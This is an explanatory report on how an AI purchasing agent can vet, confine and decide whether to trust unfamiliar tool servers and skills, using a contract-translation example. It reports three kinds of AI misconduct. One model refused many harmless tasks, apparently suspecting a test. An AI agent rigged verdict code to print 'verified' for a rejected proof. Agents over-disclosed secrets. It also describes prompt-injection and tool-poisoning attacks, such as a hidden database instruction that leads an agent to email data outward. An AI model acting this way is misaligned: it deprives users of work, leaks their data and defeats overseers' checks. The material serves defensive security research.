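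The agent can keep testing the service after the firm adopts it by mixing invented contracts at random among the real ones, perhaps one job in twenty. If the operator can't tell which contracts are invented, it can't treat them differently, so the 3/n bound applies to the whole period of use. The firm still has to limit what the service can access during real use, because some thefts leave no trace.

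### Two studies of live servers

Two large studies tested tool servers already running on the internet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, focused on logins. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested for a wider range of weaknesses. Both refer to OAuth, a common system that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password.

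| | Zhou and colleagues (May) | Padilla (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the servers came from | Two search engines for internet-connected machines | Eleven sources, including registries and search engines |
| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 |
| Needed no login at all | 40.55% | 23% (106 of 464 in one scan) |
| Servers tested in depth | 119, all using OAuth | 414 |
| Confirmed flaws | 325, with at least one on every server | 68 |

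The two rates for missing logins differ mainly because the samples differ. Sohail used only registries and found just 7 open servers among 76. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but many of those required fixed keys or passwords instead. An open server isn't necessarily dangerous, and most of the unprotected ones that Zhou and colleagues looked at were tests or demonstrations. However, one belonged to a company and let anybody query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

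Zhou and colleagues watched each server's login process, altered selected requests and confirmed every flaw by hand. The most common flaw, on 114 of the 119 servers, let anyone register a new client program with a return address of their choice. An attacker could then trick a user into approving a login and receive the resulting access code. This result can't be generalized to all servers, because the researchers chose only those that allow automatic registration and excluded many they couldn't reach or test.

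Padilla ran 34 automated test modules, leaving out those designed to overload a server, and checked the reported flaws by hand. One flaw was that a server passed search terms to its database without checking them, so a stranger could change the query. The 640 servers also offered 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to let anyone run commands without logging in. The automated tests flagged 47 servers for possible tool poisoning, but Padilla doesn't report what share of the tests' flags were correct, so this is not evidence that 47 were malicious.

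Trial results can also become useless because the server disappears. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some were probably temporary experiments or developers' laptops that had gone offline. An agent that needs a service for months should therefore check how long it has been running before spending money on tests.

### Careless and malicious services

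Neither study measured how many operators are dishonest. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assumed that the servers were honest and asked what an outsider could do to them. The flaws they found, and nearly all of those Padilla describes, are mistakes.

It is hard to judge whether a skill is malicious, even with the code in hand. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that earlier researchers had confirmed as malicious, and agreed about only 95. They judged 34 to be harmless and classed the other 28 as "risky" or "suspicious". Risky skills have a legitimate purpose but could do damage, while suspicious ones contain something whose intent is unclear, such as unexplained hidden text.

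A careless translator can be as dangerous to the firm as a dishonest one, because a competitor could take the contract from an unprotected server. But a careless operator may fix a flaw once somebody reports it, and until then the firm can use the service for documents that aren't confidential. If a service uses a planted password, that is deliberate, and no update should restore the firm's trust in its operator.

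Repeated tests are better at finding carelessness than malice. A carelessly run server has the same flaws for every visitor, including the tester. A malicious operator can behave well whenever it suspects a test, so a server that passes every security check may still belong to a competent attacker.

### Limits on probing another party's system

The firm can run almost any test on the translation package in its own sandbox, subject to the licence. A remote service runs on somebody else's computer, and many countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Good intentions are not always a defence. What counts as authorised varies between countries and may depend on the service's terms, but a server may accept a request that its operator has not permitted.

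The researchers differed in how far they took their tests. Sohail asked servers to list their tools but never called one, and waited a second between requests to the same server. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Padilla went further, sending one server a query that made its database return extra records and causing another to contact an internal address. Padilla kept none of the content, reported the flaws privately and generally gave maintainers 90 days before publishing them. These precautions are customary in security research, but Padilla's paper doesn't report that the operators had agreed to the tests.

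A purchasing agent has less justification for such probing than a researcher does, because it can choose another translator. It can reasonably read what the operator publishes and use the advertised functions normally, with invented documents, at a modest rate and the normal price. It should not guess passwords, try to break the database, overload the server or call functions that could change other people's data. The firm should ask the operator for written permission or a test account before the agent does anything more.

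When an agent tests a service under different identities, separate accounts that belong to the firm are usually safer than invented companies, which may breach the service's terms. The agent should never pose as a real person or business without their consent.

Ordinary use can also reveal data that nobody meant to publish, such as the customer records Zhou and colleagues found. An agent that finds such data should stop reading, keep no copy and let the firm inform the operator.

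## Limiting what a service can do and checking what it returns

After its tests, the purchasing agent may still not know whether either translation service is honest. It can use one anyway if the possible loss is small or if it can check the result. To keep the loss small, it has to limit all three exposures: the service's code on the firm's computer, the service's text in the model's context, and the data, credentials and money that leave the firm.

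### Confining local code

Even after a user approves a tool call, the program that carries it out may be able to do things the user did not approve. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every tool server in a container or virtual machine with read-only files, a short list of permitted network addresses, and limits on memory and processor use. The translation package could read only the folder containing the contract and write only to another folder. It would have no network access unless it needed a model on another machine.

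*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that confines tool servers in this way. Each server has a list of permissions, much like an Android app, and separate software enforces the list without any change to the server. In one example, a malicious map server's code seems to contact Google but assembles a different address as it runs. Allowing the server to contact only Google's address blocks the connection. Enforcement added about 0.6 milliseconds on average.

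Choosing permissions is harder than enforcing them. Bühler and colleagues automatically generated permission lists from servers' source code, and the developers who replied confirmed 80.9% of them as correct. If a server is hostile, this method could grant any permission the attacker's code needs, so the agent should base the permissions on the task instead.

*My Credentials, Please* confirmed 150 cases in which manipulated input made a tool reach files outside its proper scope. The researchers counted a case as confirmed only if a sandbox blocked it and still let ordinary requests through, so the 150 cases are not a success rate for sandboxing. But they show that tight limits are often compatible with normal work.

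Confinement can't prevent misuse of the access it allows. If the translation package must send text to a model on another machine, it can send the whole contract there.

### Narrow credentials and spending caps

A credential does less damage in the wrong hands if it works for only one service and expires soon. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, an agent that requests an access token must name the server the token is for, and servers must reject tokens issued for other servers. If the translation server's operator presents the agent's token to the firm's email server, the email server should refuse it because it was issued for the translation server.

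This protection works only if the email server checks the token and the service that issues tokens supports the restriction. *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), an Internet-Draft, points out that a client has no standard way to confirm which services a token is valid for. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, as WorkOS (2026) notes, so some servers may ask for a fixed key that works until somebody cancels it. In that case, the agent should create a separate key for that server with the fewest possible permissions. Often the agent can avoid giving access at all, for instance by sending a copy of the contract instead of a login to the folder.

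Spending caps limit the money at risk. With only a cap on each new service, losses can still add up across services, and one operator using ten names could collect ten payments. The firm therefore also needs a cap on total spending across all unfamiliar services, perhaps $60 a job and $150 a day. The payment account should enforce these caps, because injected text could cause the model to ignore a cap that exists only in its instructions. A cap lowers the confidence the agent needs before it pays, but it does not protect the supplier's prices.

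Limits also block some legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, to test restrictions on delegated permissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with the restrictions, even though the test simulated a person approving the actions that needed approval.

### Sending less data

A translator needs the contract's wording but rarely its figures. Before sending the text, the firm can use a simple local program to replace names, prices and account numbers with markers such as AMOUNT-1, then restore the originals in the translation. The clauses may still reveal sensitive information, and a marker can hide context that the translator needs.

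This filtering should happen outside the model, because a model may disclose too much to a party it trusts. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations between an agent that held secrets and another that asked for its help. Its 19 scenes are set in companies, deep-sea exploration and a Mars colony. In one, the manager of a gold company has dinner with a client, Jay, who asks about the company's finances and its warehouse password. The prompt tells the manager either "You don't trust Jay at all" or "you trust Jay very much".

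The researchers ran 1,488 conversations with four models, three levels of trust and three software frameworks for connecting agents. They measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the agent disclosed more than the task required. The table gives the rates for one framework, AgentScope.

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
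| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The framework mattered too. With AutoGen, DeepSeek's rate was already 38% at low trust and rose to 56% at high trust.

Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. Dividing the secrets among several agents reduced Llama's rate at high trust from 71% to 38%. But it raised the rate at low trust from 5% to 15%, partly because the scoring counted the extra messages as slight exposure. Adding an agent to supervise disclosures reduced the high-trust rate to 36%.

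These figures are weak evidence of how often deployed agents leak data. The secrets were invented, and the agents had no tools or network access. The trust setting also changed how readily the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave, so the experiment may have produced part of the increase. In some scenes it is debatable what counts as too much disclosure, such as when the warehouse is on fire and an employee asks for the password to help save the gold. The paper reports that higher trust also helped agents complete their tasks, but the success rates it gives for Llama are identical to Llama's over-exposure rates, so they are not separate evidence of a benefit.

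The experiments suggest that describing a partner as trusted can make an agent less careful. They didn't test how agents behave when trust is based on evidence, such as a verified identity or a long record, because the prompts included none. The purchasing agent should still keep labels like "trusted partner" out of the model's context, since a hostile counterpart could supply one.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

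The remaining risk is that text from the service could steer the agent's other tools. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by having one model plan and another read the text. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to have the contract translated and to email the renewal date to a colleague, Anna.

1. The planner, a model that sees only the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools, writes a short program: send the contract to the translator, find the renewal date in the result, and email it to Anna.
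2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model reads the translation and extracts the date. This reader has no tools, and the planner never sees the translation.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the firm's policies, such as a rule that contract text may go only to employees.

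If the translation contains a hidden instruction to email the firm's archive to a stranger, it may fool the reader, but the reader can't send email. The program has no step for sending the archive, and the translation can't add one.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Newer measurements show a larger loss of performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL for agents that give work to one another.

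| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks without refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test, so its row excludes the tasks it refused. Stronger models' success rates generally fell less, but not always. On a separate set of industrial equipment tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced Fable 5's success rate from 88.4% to 67.0%, but GPT-5.5's only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

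Most failures happened because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If the translation refers to an appendix that nobody sent, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. Anticipating such needs is harder in longer tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL failed even more often on AgentDojo, completing 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59. That comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

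In return, the share of attacks that succeeded in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with Multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so adding it reduced the number of tasks completed with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's limited attacks, since a large public competition produced attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

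### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted. This is a serious gap when the tool belongs to a stranger, because a poisoned description would go straight to the planner. The purchasing agent can avoid this by giving the planner a description the firm wrote itself, such as "takes Polish text and returns English text".

Passing work between agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the hidden instruction as part of the request. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary but also emailed the data to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions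 and data through separate channels. The firm can enforce that separation among its own agents but can't make a stranger's agent do the same.

Untrusted text can also influence choices already written into the program. Suppose the program renews the contract if the price has risen by less than 5% and otherwise asks an employee. A translator who changes one figure can trigger the renewal without injecting any instruction. The protection limits which actions the agent can take, but the agent still has to check whether the information it acts on is true.

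### Results that are cheap to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a service claims to have solved a set of equations, the agent can put the values back in and see whether they work, no matter who runs the service.

| Result | Inexpensive check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to equations | Substitute the values | Whether they were the right equations |
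| Claim that no solution exists | Check a formal proof | Whether the proof is about the right problem |
| Computer code | Run the firm's own tests in a sandbox | Behaviour the tests don't cover |
| Translation | Compare figures, dates and markers | Whether the meaning is right |
| Advice | Check the facts it cites | Whether it is good advice |
| Promise of secrecy | None | Whether the operator keeps it |

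A claim that something doesn't exist is harder to check than a claim that it does. Suppose the firm asks an unknown service for the cheapest delivery schedule. The agent can easily confirm that the schedule works, but it can't easily confirm that there is no cheaper one. Programs called solvers answer such questions, and some can also write a certificate, which is a proof in small steps that another program can check.

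For example, can x and y each be true or false in a way that satisfies all four of these conditions?

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, condition 1 makes y true, which breaks condition 2. So x must be true. Condition 3 then makes y true, which breaks condition 4, so no combination works. A certificate lists these steps and the conditions each one uses, so the checker can check them without searching for a solution. Real certificates can be several gigabytes.

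The checker may also have errors. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write checkers and machine-checked proofs that the checkers accept only valid certificates. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 software packages, but these were Philipp's own packages, and coverage may be lower on other code. Philipp also found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One solver ignored some commands in its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem. An agent should therefore check the certificate against its own copy of the question, not the service's restatement of it.

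Even with these checkers, Philipp lists several things that a user must still trust:

- The core of the proof assistant Isabelle, its code generator and the compilers.
- The part of the verification tool Verus that translates programs into logic, and its standard library.
- The programs that read the input files, and for some problems the program that expands general rules into specific cases.
- The specifications, which state what the checkers are supposed to prove.
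- The code that prints the verdict.
- The scripts that prevent the AI agents from weakening the specifications or hiding gaps in the proofs.

The hardware and operating system also belong on this list. Philipp had a person review the specifications, about 5,100 lines, but nobody reviewed the rest of the roughly 130,000 lines of proofs and code that the agents wrote. The code that prints the verdict is on the list because formal verification can miss a harmful change to it. In one test, an AI agent altered this code so that a certain setting made it print "verified" for a rejected proof, and the altered program still passed formal verification.

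Such proofs also leave secrecy open. Philipp notes that a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere could still satisfy its formal specification.

The purchasing agent can check only parts of a translation. It can look for missing markers that it had put into the contract, which would reveal many missing passages. It can also compare dates and clause numbers with the original, but none of these checks would detect that "shall" had become "may".

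### Asking a second service

When the agent can't check an answer directly, it can ask two services and compare. Suppose each translator misreads a given clause with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both misread it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each translation has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 3.9%, so the second translation adds little. The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured the correlation between the forecasting errors of models from three suppliers. Translation errors may be less correlated.

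Two services that use the same model can easily make the same mistake, and the agent may not know that they share a model. Using models from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Sharing a supplier raised agreement by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different suppliers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) later tested small models on numerical estimates and found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and others.

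Voting among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

Duplicate requests work better against tampering. If one translator changes a price, an apparently unrelated translator is very unlikely to make the same change unless one operator secretly runs both services. If the translations disagree, the agent has good reason to ask a person who reads Polish. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is right. The second request also gives the contract to another stranger, so the agent should send only the clauses where an error would be expensive.

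### Harms that remain

Nobody can take back data once another party has a copy. The firm can cancel a token or dispute a payment, but it can't confirm that an operator has deleted a contract. It therefore has to decide what to disclose before it sends the first request. The firm should also consider how long the information will stay sensitive, since a supplier's prices may be out of date in a year while its bank details may not change for a decade.

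Permissions that are each harmless can also be harmful together. *My Credentials, Please* gives an example from Anthropic's tool server for Git, a system that tracks changes to files. One tool marks a file for the next saved version, and another displays the changes in marked files. The first tool accepted files from outside the project, so an attacker who could influence its input could use it to mark a file of passwords, then use the second tool to display the contents. Someone approving the calls one at a time might see nothing wrong with either.

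The purchasing agent has a similar combination. It needs to read past contracts and send email, so an instruction hidden in a translation could make it email the contract archive to an outsider. The firm should therefore review the agent's permissions together. It could block access to the archive whenever the agent's context contains text from a stranger, or let the agent email only existing contacts.

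## Turning the evidence into a decision

By now the purchasing agent may have a valid signature, a few customer reports, a clean scan and the results of a sandboxed trial. Whether it should send the contract depends on how likely the service is to be honest and on what the firm could gain or lose by using it.

### How sure the agent needs to be

Let p be the probability that the service is honest, G the firm's gain if it is, and L the firm's loss if it isn't. Using the service pays off on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

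p > L/(G + L)

Suppose the unknown translator would save the firm $5 compared with a translation company it already uses, but would cost it $5,000 if it were dishonest and sold the supplier's prices. The agent should use the translator only if the probability that it is honest is above 5,000/5,005, or 99.9%. If the firm caps the loss at $50, such as by replacing prices and bank details with placeholders, the threshold falls to 50/55, or about 91%.

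The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds that a service is honest are p/(1 − p), and under the rule they must exceed L/G, which is 1,000 to 1 for the full contract and 10 to 1 for the redacted one.

The gain depends on the alternatives. If no known translator could finish before the renewal deadline, and missing it would cost the firm $200, the required odds for the full contract would fall to 25 to 1.

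This calculation treats a careless operator the same as a dishonest one. The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $5, so a firm that a single loss could ruin should require higher odds that the operator is trustworthy.

### Combining the results of several checks

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from an honest service)/(chance of this result from a malicious service)

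Suppose one comparable service in a hundred is malicious, so the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the service is honest. Honest services pass a certain check 95% of the time and malicious ones 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which gives about 470 to 1, or 99.79%, still short of 99.9%. Passing a second, independent check with the same pass rates raises the odds to about 2,234 to 1, or 99.96%. Failing a check multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.80, or one-sixteenth.

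| Results so far | Odds that the service is honest | Send the full contract? | Send the redacted contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 99 to 1 | No | Yes |
| One pass | 470 to 1 | No | Yes |
| Two passes | 2,234 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One pass, one failure | 29 to 1 | No | Yes |
| One failure | 6 to 1 | No | No |

The starting odds are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how many translation services are malicious, but they can change the answer. Koi counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, which gives starting odds of about 7 to 1. A skill from that marketplace would have to pass four such checks to exceed 1,000 to 1. An agent that doesn't know the starting odds can try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

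### Checks that share a point of failure

The agent can multiply the two ratios only if the second result adds information to the first. If two scanners search for the same list of known malware, any service that passes one will pass the other, so the second pass leaves the odds at 470 to 1. Partial overlap can also change the decision. If 98% of the honest services that passed the first check also pass the second, along with 60% of the malicious ones, the odds rise only to about 768 to 1.

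| Evidence that looks like two checks | What both depend on |
|---|---|
| A valid signature and valid build provenance | The maintainer's account |
| Many GitHub stars and frequent updates | Activity that fake accounts can produce |
| Good scores from two reputation services | The same customer reports |
| Clean verdicts from two language-model scanners | The same text, and often similar models |
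| A clean trial and a good record | How the service behaves before it has a reason to cheat |

Language models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

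Checks that examine different things are more likely to add information. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one of them. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus products, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 14. A pass from SkillSpector would therefore multiply the odds against this kind of malware by at most 206/192, or 1.07, even if every harmless skill passed. ClawHub's review is done by a language model that sees the scanners' results, so these figures show how the scanners differ but not how accurate they are.

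Several scanners together can still miss problems. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners with reference judgements on a pool of 276 cases. An estimated 24% of the cases that no scanner flagged deserved a flag, although many flags indicate a risk rather than malice.

### When another check is worth its cost

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. With the full contract and odds of 99 to 1, a single check has no value, because the agent would refuse the service whether it passed or failed. A plan to run two independent checks does have value. An honest service passes both about 90% of the time and a malicious one 4% of the time, so the firm gains on average

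0.99 × 0.9025 × $5 − 0.01 × 0.04 × $5,000 ≈ $2.47

The agent runs the second check only if the service passes the first, so it pays for 1.94 checks on average. The plan makes sense if each check costs less than about $1.27. The language-model scans that Yang and colleagues tested cost at most 55 cents, but two such scans would not be independent.

With the redacted contract, the agent could skip the checks and gain $4.45 on average. One check would raise this to $4.60, so the check is worth at most 15 cents. Redacting the contract is therefore worth more than both checks, even if they were free, provided the redaction costs little and doesn't spoil the translation.

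If one failure is enough to reject a service, the agent should start with checks that are cheap and likely to rule it out. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, gives the exact rule for independent checks: run them in increasing order of c/q, where c is the cost of a check and q the chance that the service fails it. Suppose an agent has many doubtful candidates and three checks:

| Check | Cost (c) | Share of candidates that fail (q) | c/q |
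|---|---|---|---|
| Name and publication date | $0.01 | 40% | $0.03 |
| Scan | $0.50 | 30% | $1.67 |
| Sandboxed trial | $2.00 | 20% | $10.00 |

The agent spends an average of $1.15 per candidate in this order, compared with $2.41 in the reverse order. The saving is much smaller when most candidates pass everything.

Finding the best order is much harder when the checks overlap, but an agent with five or six checks can compare every possible order. It also has to estimate the failure rates. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) suggests giving each rate a range and choosing the plan that costs least in the worst case.

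### Attackers adapt to the rule

The 20% pass rate for malicious services can rise, because an attacker can run a public scanner on its own code and revise the code until it passes. If the rate rises to 60%, two passes raise the odds from 99 to 1 to only about 248 to 1. An agent that still assumed 20% would wrongly conclude from the same two passes that the odds were 2,234 to 1.

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) explains that people alter whatever a rule measures without changing their true quality. Keeping the rule secret doesn't remove the incentive to do this. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants, who will still try to improve their chances even if they don't know exactly how a college decides.

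Published pass rates also tend to make checks look more reliable than they are, because researchers measure them on malicious services that someone has already caught. An agent should trust a check less as it becomes popular, and choose some of its tests at random. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a reference from a law firm whose key the agent can verify, should lose its value more slowly than a star count.

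### One score or several

Many systems reduce all the evidence to a single score. This is convenient, but a good result on one measure can hide a terrible result on another. A service that scores 0.95 on three measures and 0.15 on the fourth has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on all four.

In *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, a draft for a proposed agent protocol, Hood (2026) tries to keep the convenience of a score while avoiding this problem. A tier records how well an agent's identity has been verified, and a separate score between 0 and 1 summarises its behaviour. A well-verified agent can therefore score 0.30 while one with an unverified identity scores 0.85. The issuer can also publish the parts of the score: provenance, attestation, past behaviour, reputation among other agents, and compliance with policy. Hood recommends that a low result for provenance or attestation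 dominate the total, however good the other parts are.

The score is not a probability, so the agent can't put it into the threshold rule. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, which Hood describes as neutral. If the purchasing agent read 0.50 as an even chance of fraud, it would reject every newcomer. To convert a score into a probability, it would need to know how often services with that score have caused losses. Hood compares the system to credit scores, but lenders can check those against decades of repayment records, and agents have no comparable history yet. The draft also lets each issuer choose its own formula, and a compromised issuer could give any agent any score.

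Hood would have agents ignore scores older than a set limit, which ranges from 24 hours for reading information to 30 seconds for payments. But the draft lets issuers take up to five minutes to refresh the scores of agents that make payments. If an issuer took the full five minutes, its scores would be too old for a payment 90% of the time. Recalculating a score also adds no information if nobody has examined the service since the last calculation.

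*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) separates six questions about evidence. Suppose the translation company sends a signed record stating that it has deleted the contract. The firm would ask whether the company issued the record, whether anyone has changed it, whether it follows the agreed format, whether the firm's policy accepts it, whether it is enough for this decision, and whether it has any legal effect. A valid signature helps answer only the first two questions. Li and Xia call it "evidence laundering" when a compromised system puts a false account into a correctly signed record. They recommend some evidence that the issuer doesn't control, an effective way to challenge the record, or a qualified outside assessment.

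Li and Xia also propose a test for systems that exchange such evidence. It has four pass-or-fail gates:

- The agent's identity and authority for the task are valid.
- A recorded decision matches what actually happened.
- An outside party can reach the right conclusion without private information from the system under test.
- The system responds properly to missing, outdated or conflicting evidence.

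No score can make up for a failed gate, and the other results stay separate. Each piece of evidence is marked verified, rejected, uncertain or escalated. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has run the test yet.

A veto is compatible with Bayes' rule if honest services almost never trigger it. Suppose one honest service in 10,000 would use a planted password, compared with one malicious service in ten. If a service used the password, the odds that it is honest would be multiplied by 0.001, falling from 2,234:1 to about 2:1. Noisy checks make poor vetoes. If honest services pass each of five independent checks 95% of the time, rejecting every service that fails at least one check would turn away 23% of the honest ones.

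### The choices open to the agent

The agent can do more than accept or refuse. With odds of 470 to 1, the purchasing agent has several reasonable options:

- Use the new service with limits, by sending the redacted contract.
- Test further, if an independent check costs less than it is worth.
- Pay $5 more for the translation company the firm already knows.
- Ask a person, if the agent can't estimate the loss or the evidence conflicts.

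Refusing makes sense when even the redacted contract is too risky, and a single failed check would make it so. The agent can still use a known service if there is one. If the agent refuses only because it lacks evidence, it should record the service as untested, not malicious, so that it can reconsider it later.

### Withdrawing trust

The agent should recalculate the odds when the service changes its host, tool definitions or owner, when someone reports misconduct, and before it sends more valuable data.

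News of a problem may not reach everyone who uses the service. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a phone network in which one company's agent relies on another company's tool. When the tool starts giving bad settings, its owner restricts it internally, but the other company's agent keeps using it because nobody has told the agent about the restriction. The paper proposes a standard that would send a notice whenever a tool's trust status changes and search past records for services and settings that the tool had influenced. A restricted tool would have to go through a period of monitored use before returning to full trust. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar have so far tested the design only in simulations.

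The purchasing agent could follow the same pattern. If a planted email address receives a message, the agent should stop sending work, cancel the service's tokens, and list every contract it sent and every decision that relied on a translation. It should withdraw trust quickly and restore it slowly, because a mistaken suspension costs the firm $5 per job, while a mistaken renewal could cost $5,000. But competitors could abuse this by sending false warnings, so a warning from a stranger should lead to a temporary pause and a check, not a permanent ban.

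### How models decide whom to check

Language models don't necessarily follow a threshold rule. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured their trust by making them pay to check a teammate's work. In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and that answer supplies one part. For the other parts, it sees only which teammates have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

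In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and each keeps its remaining coins as its score. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

The model under test played three agents, and a script controlled whether the fourth was right. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

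| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Reduction | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

Four models reduced their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when the partner was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini reduced it less, and Chen's text and appendix are inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant.

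Trust also fell after failures. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong in two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game instead of 1.33. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Chen reports that most models regained trust more slowly than they had first formed it, and had not fully regained it after eleven games. Sonnet is an exception in the table, where a single early failure barely changed its average.

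The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after two consecutive failures, but 24% when the two failures were four games apart, so it was not simply counting failures.

Excessive checking reduced survival. In the games with an unreliable partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.61 checks per game and its agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 1.87 checks and 84% for GPT-5.1. Among Flash's agents, 99% of deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password. Flash is a smaller model, so weaker reasoning may explain some of its losses. Chen concludes that requiring as much checking as possible is not a safety policy. That is right for this game, where hesitation can be fatal, but for the purchasing agent, hesitation usually costs $5.

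The experiment gives limited evidence about first encounters. It measures how trust changes over repeated games with a teammate who shares the same goal and never tries to deceive. The version without memory comes closest to meeting a stranger, and in it some models made about two checks per game and others as many as six, although they all faced the same costs. A check in the game reveals the right answer, but no check can reveal whether a translator will keep a secret. Chen ran each condition with a reliable partner only five times per model and each condition with failures ten times.

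The drop in checking could still help an attacker. A service that plans a rug pull can supply several good results first, and four of these models would then check it much less.

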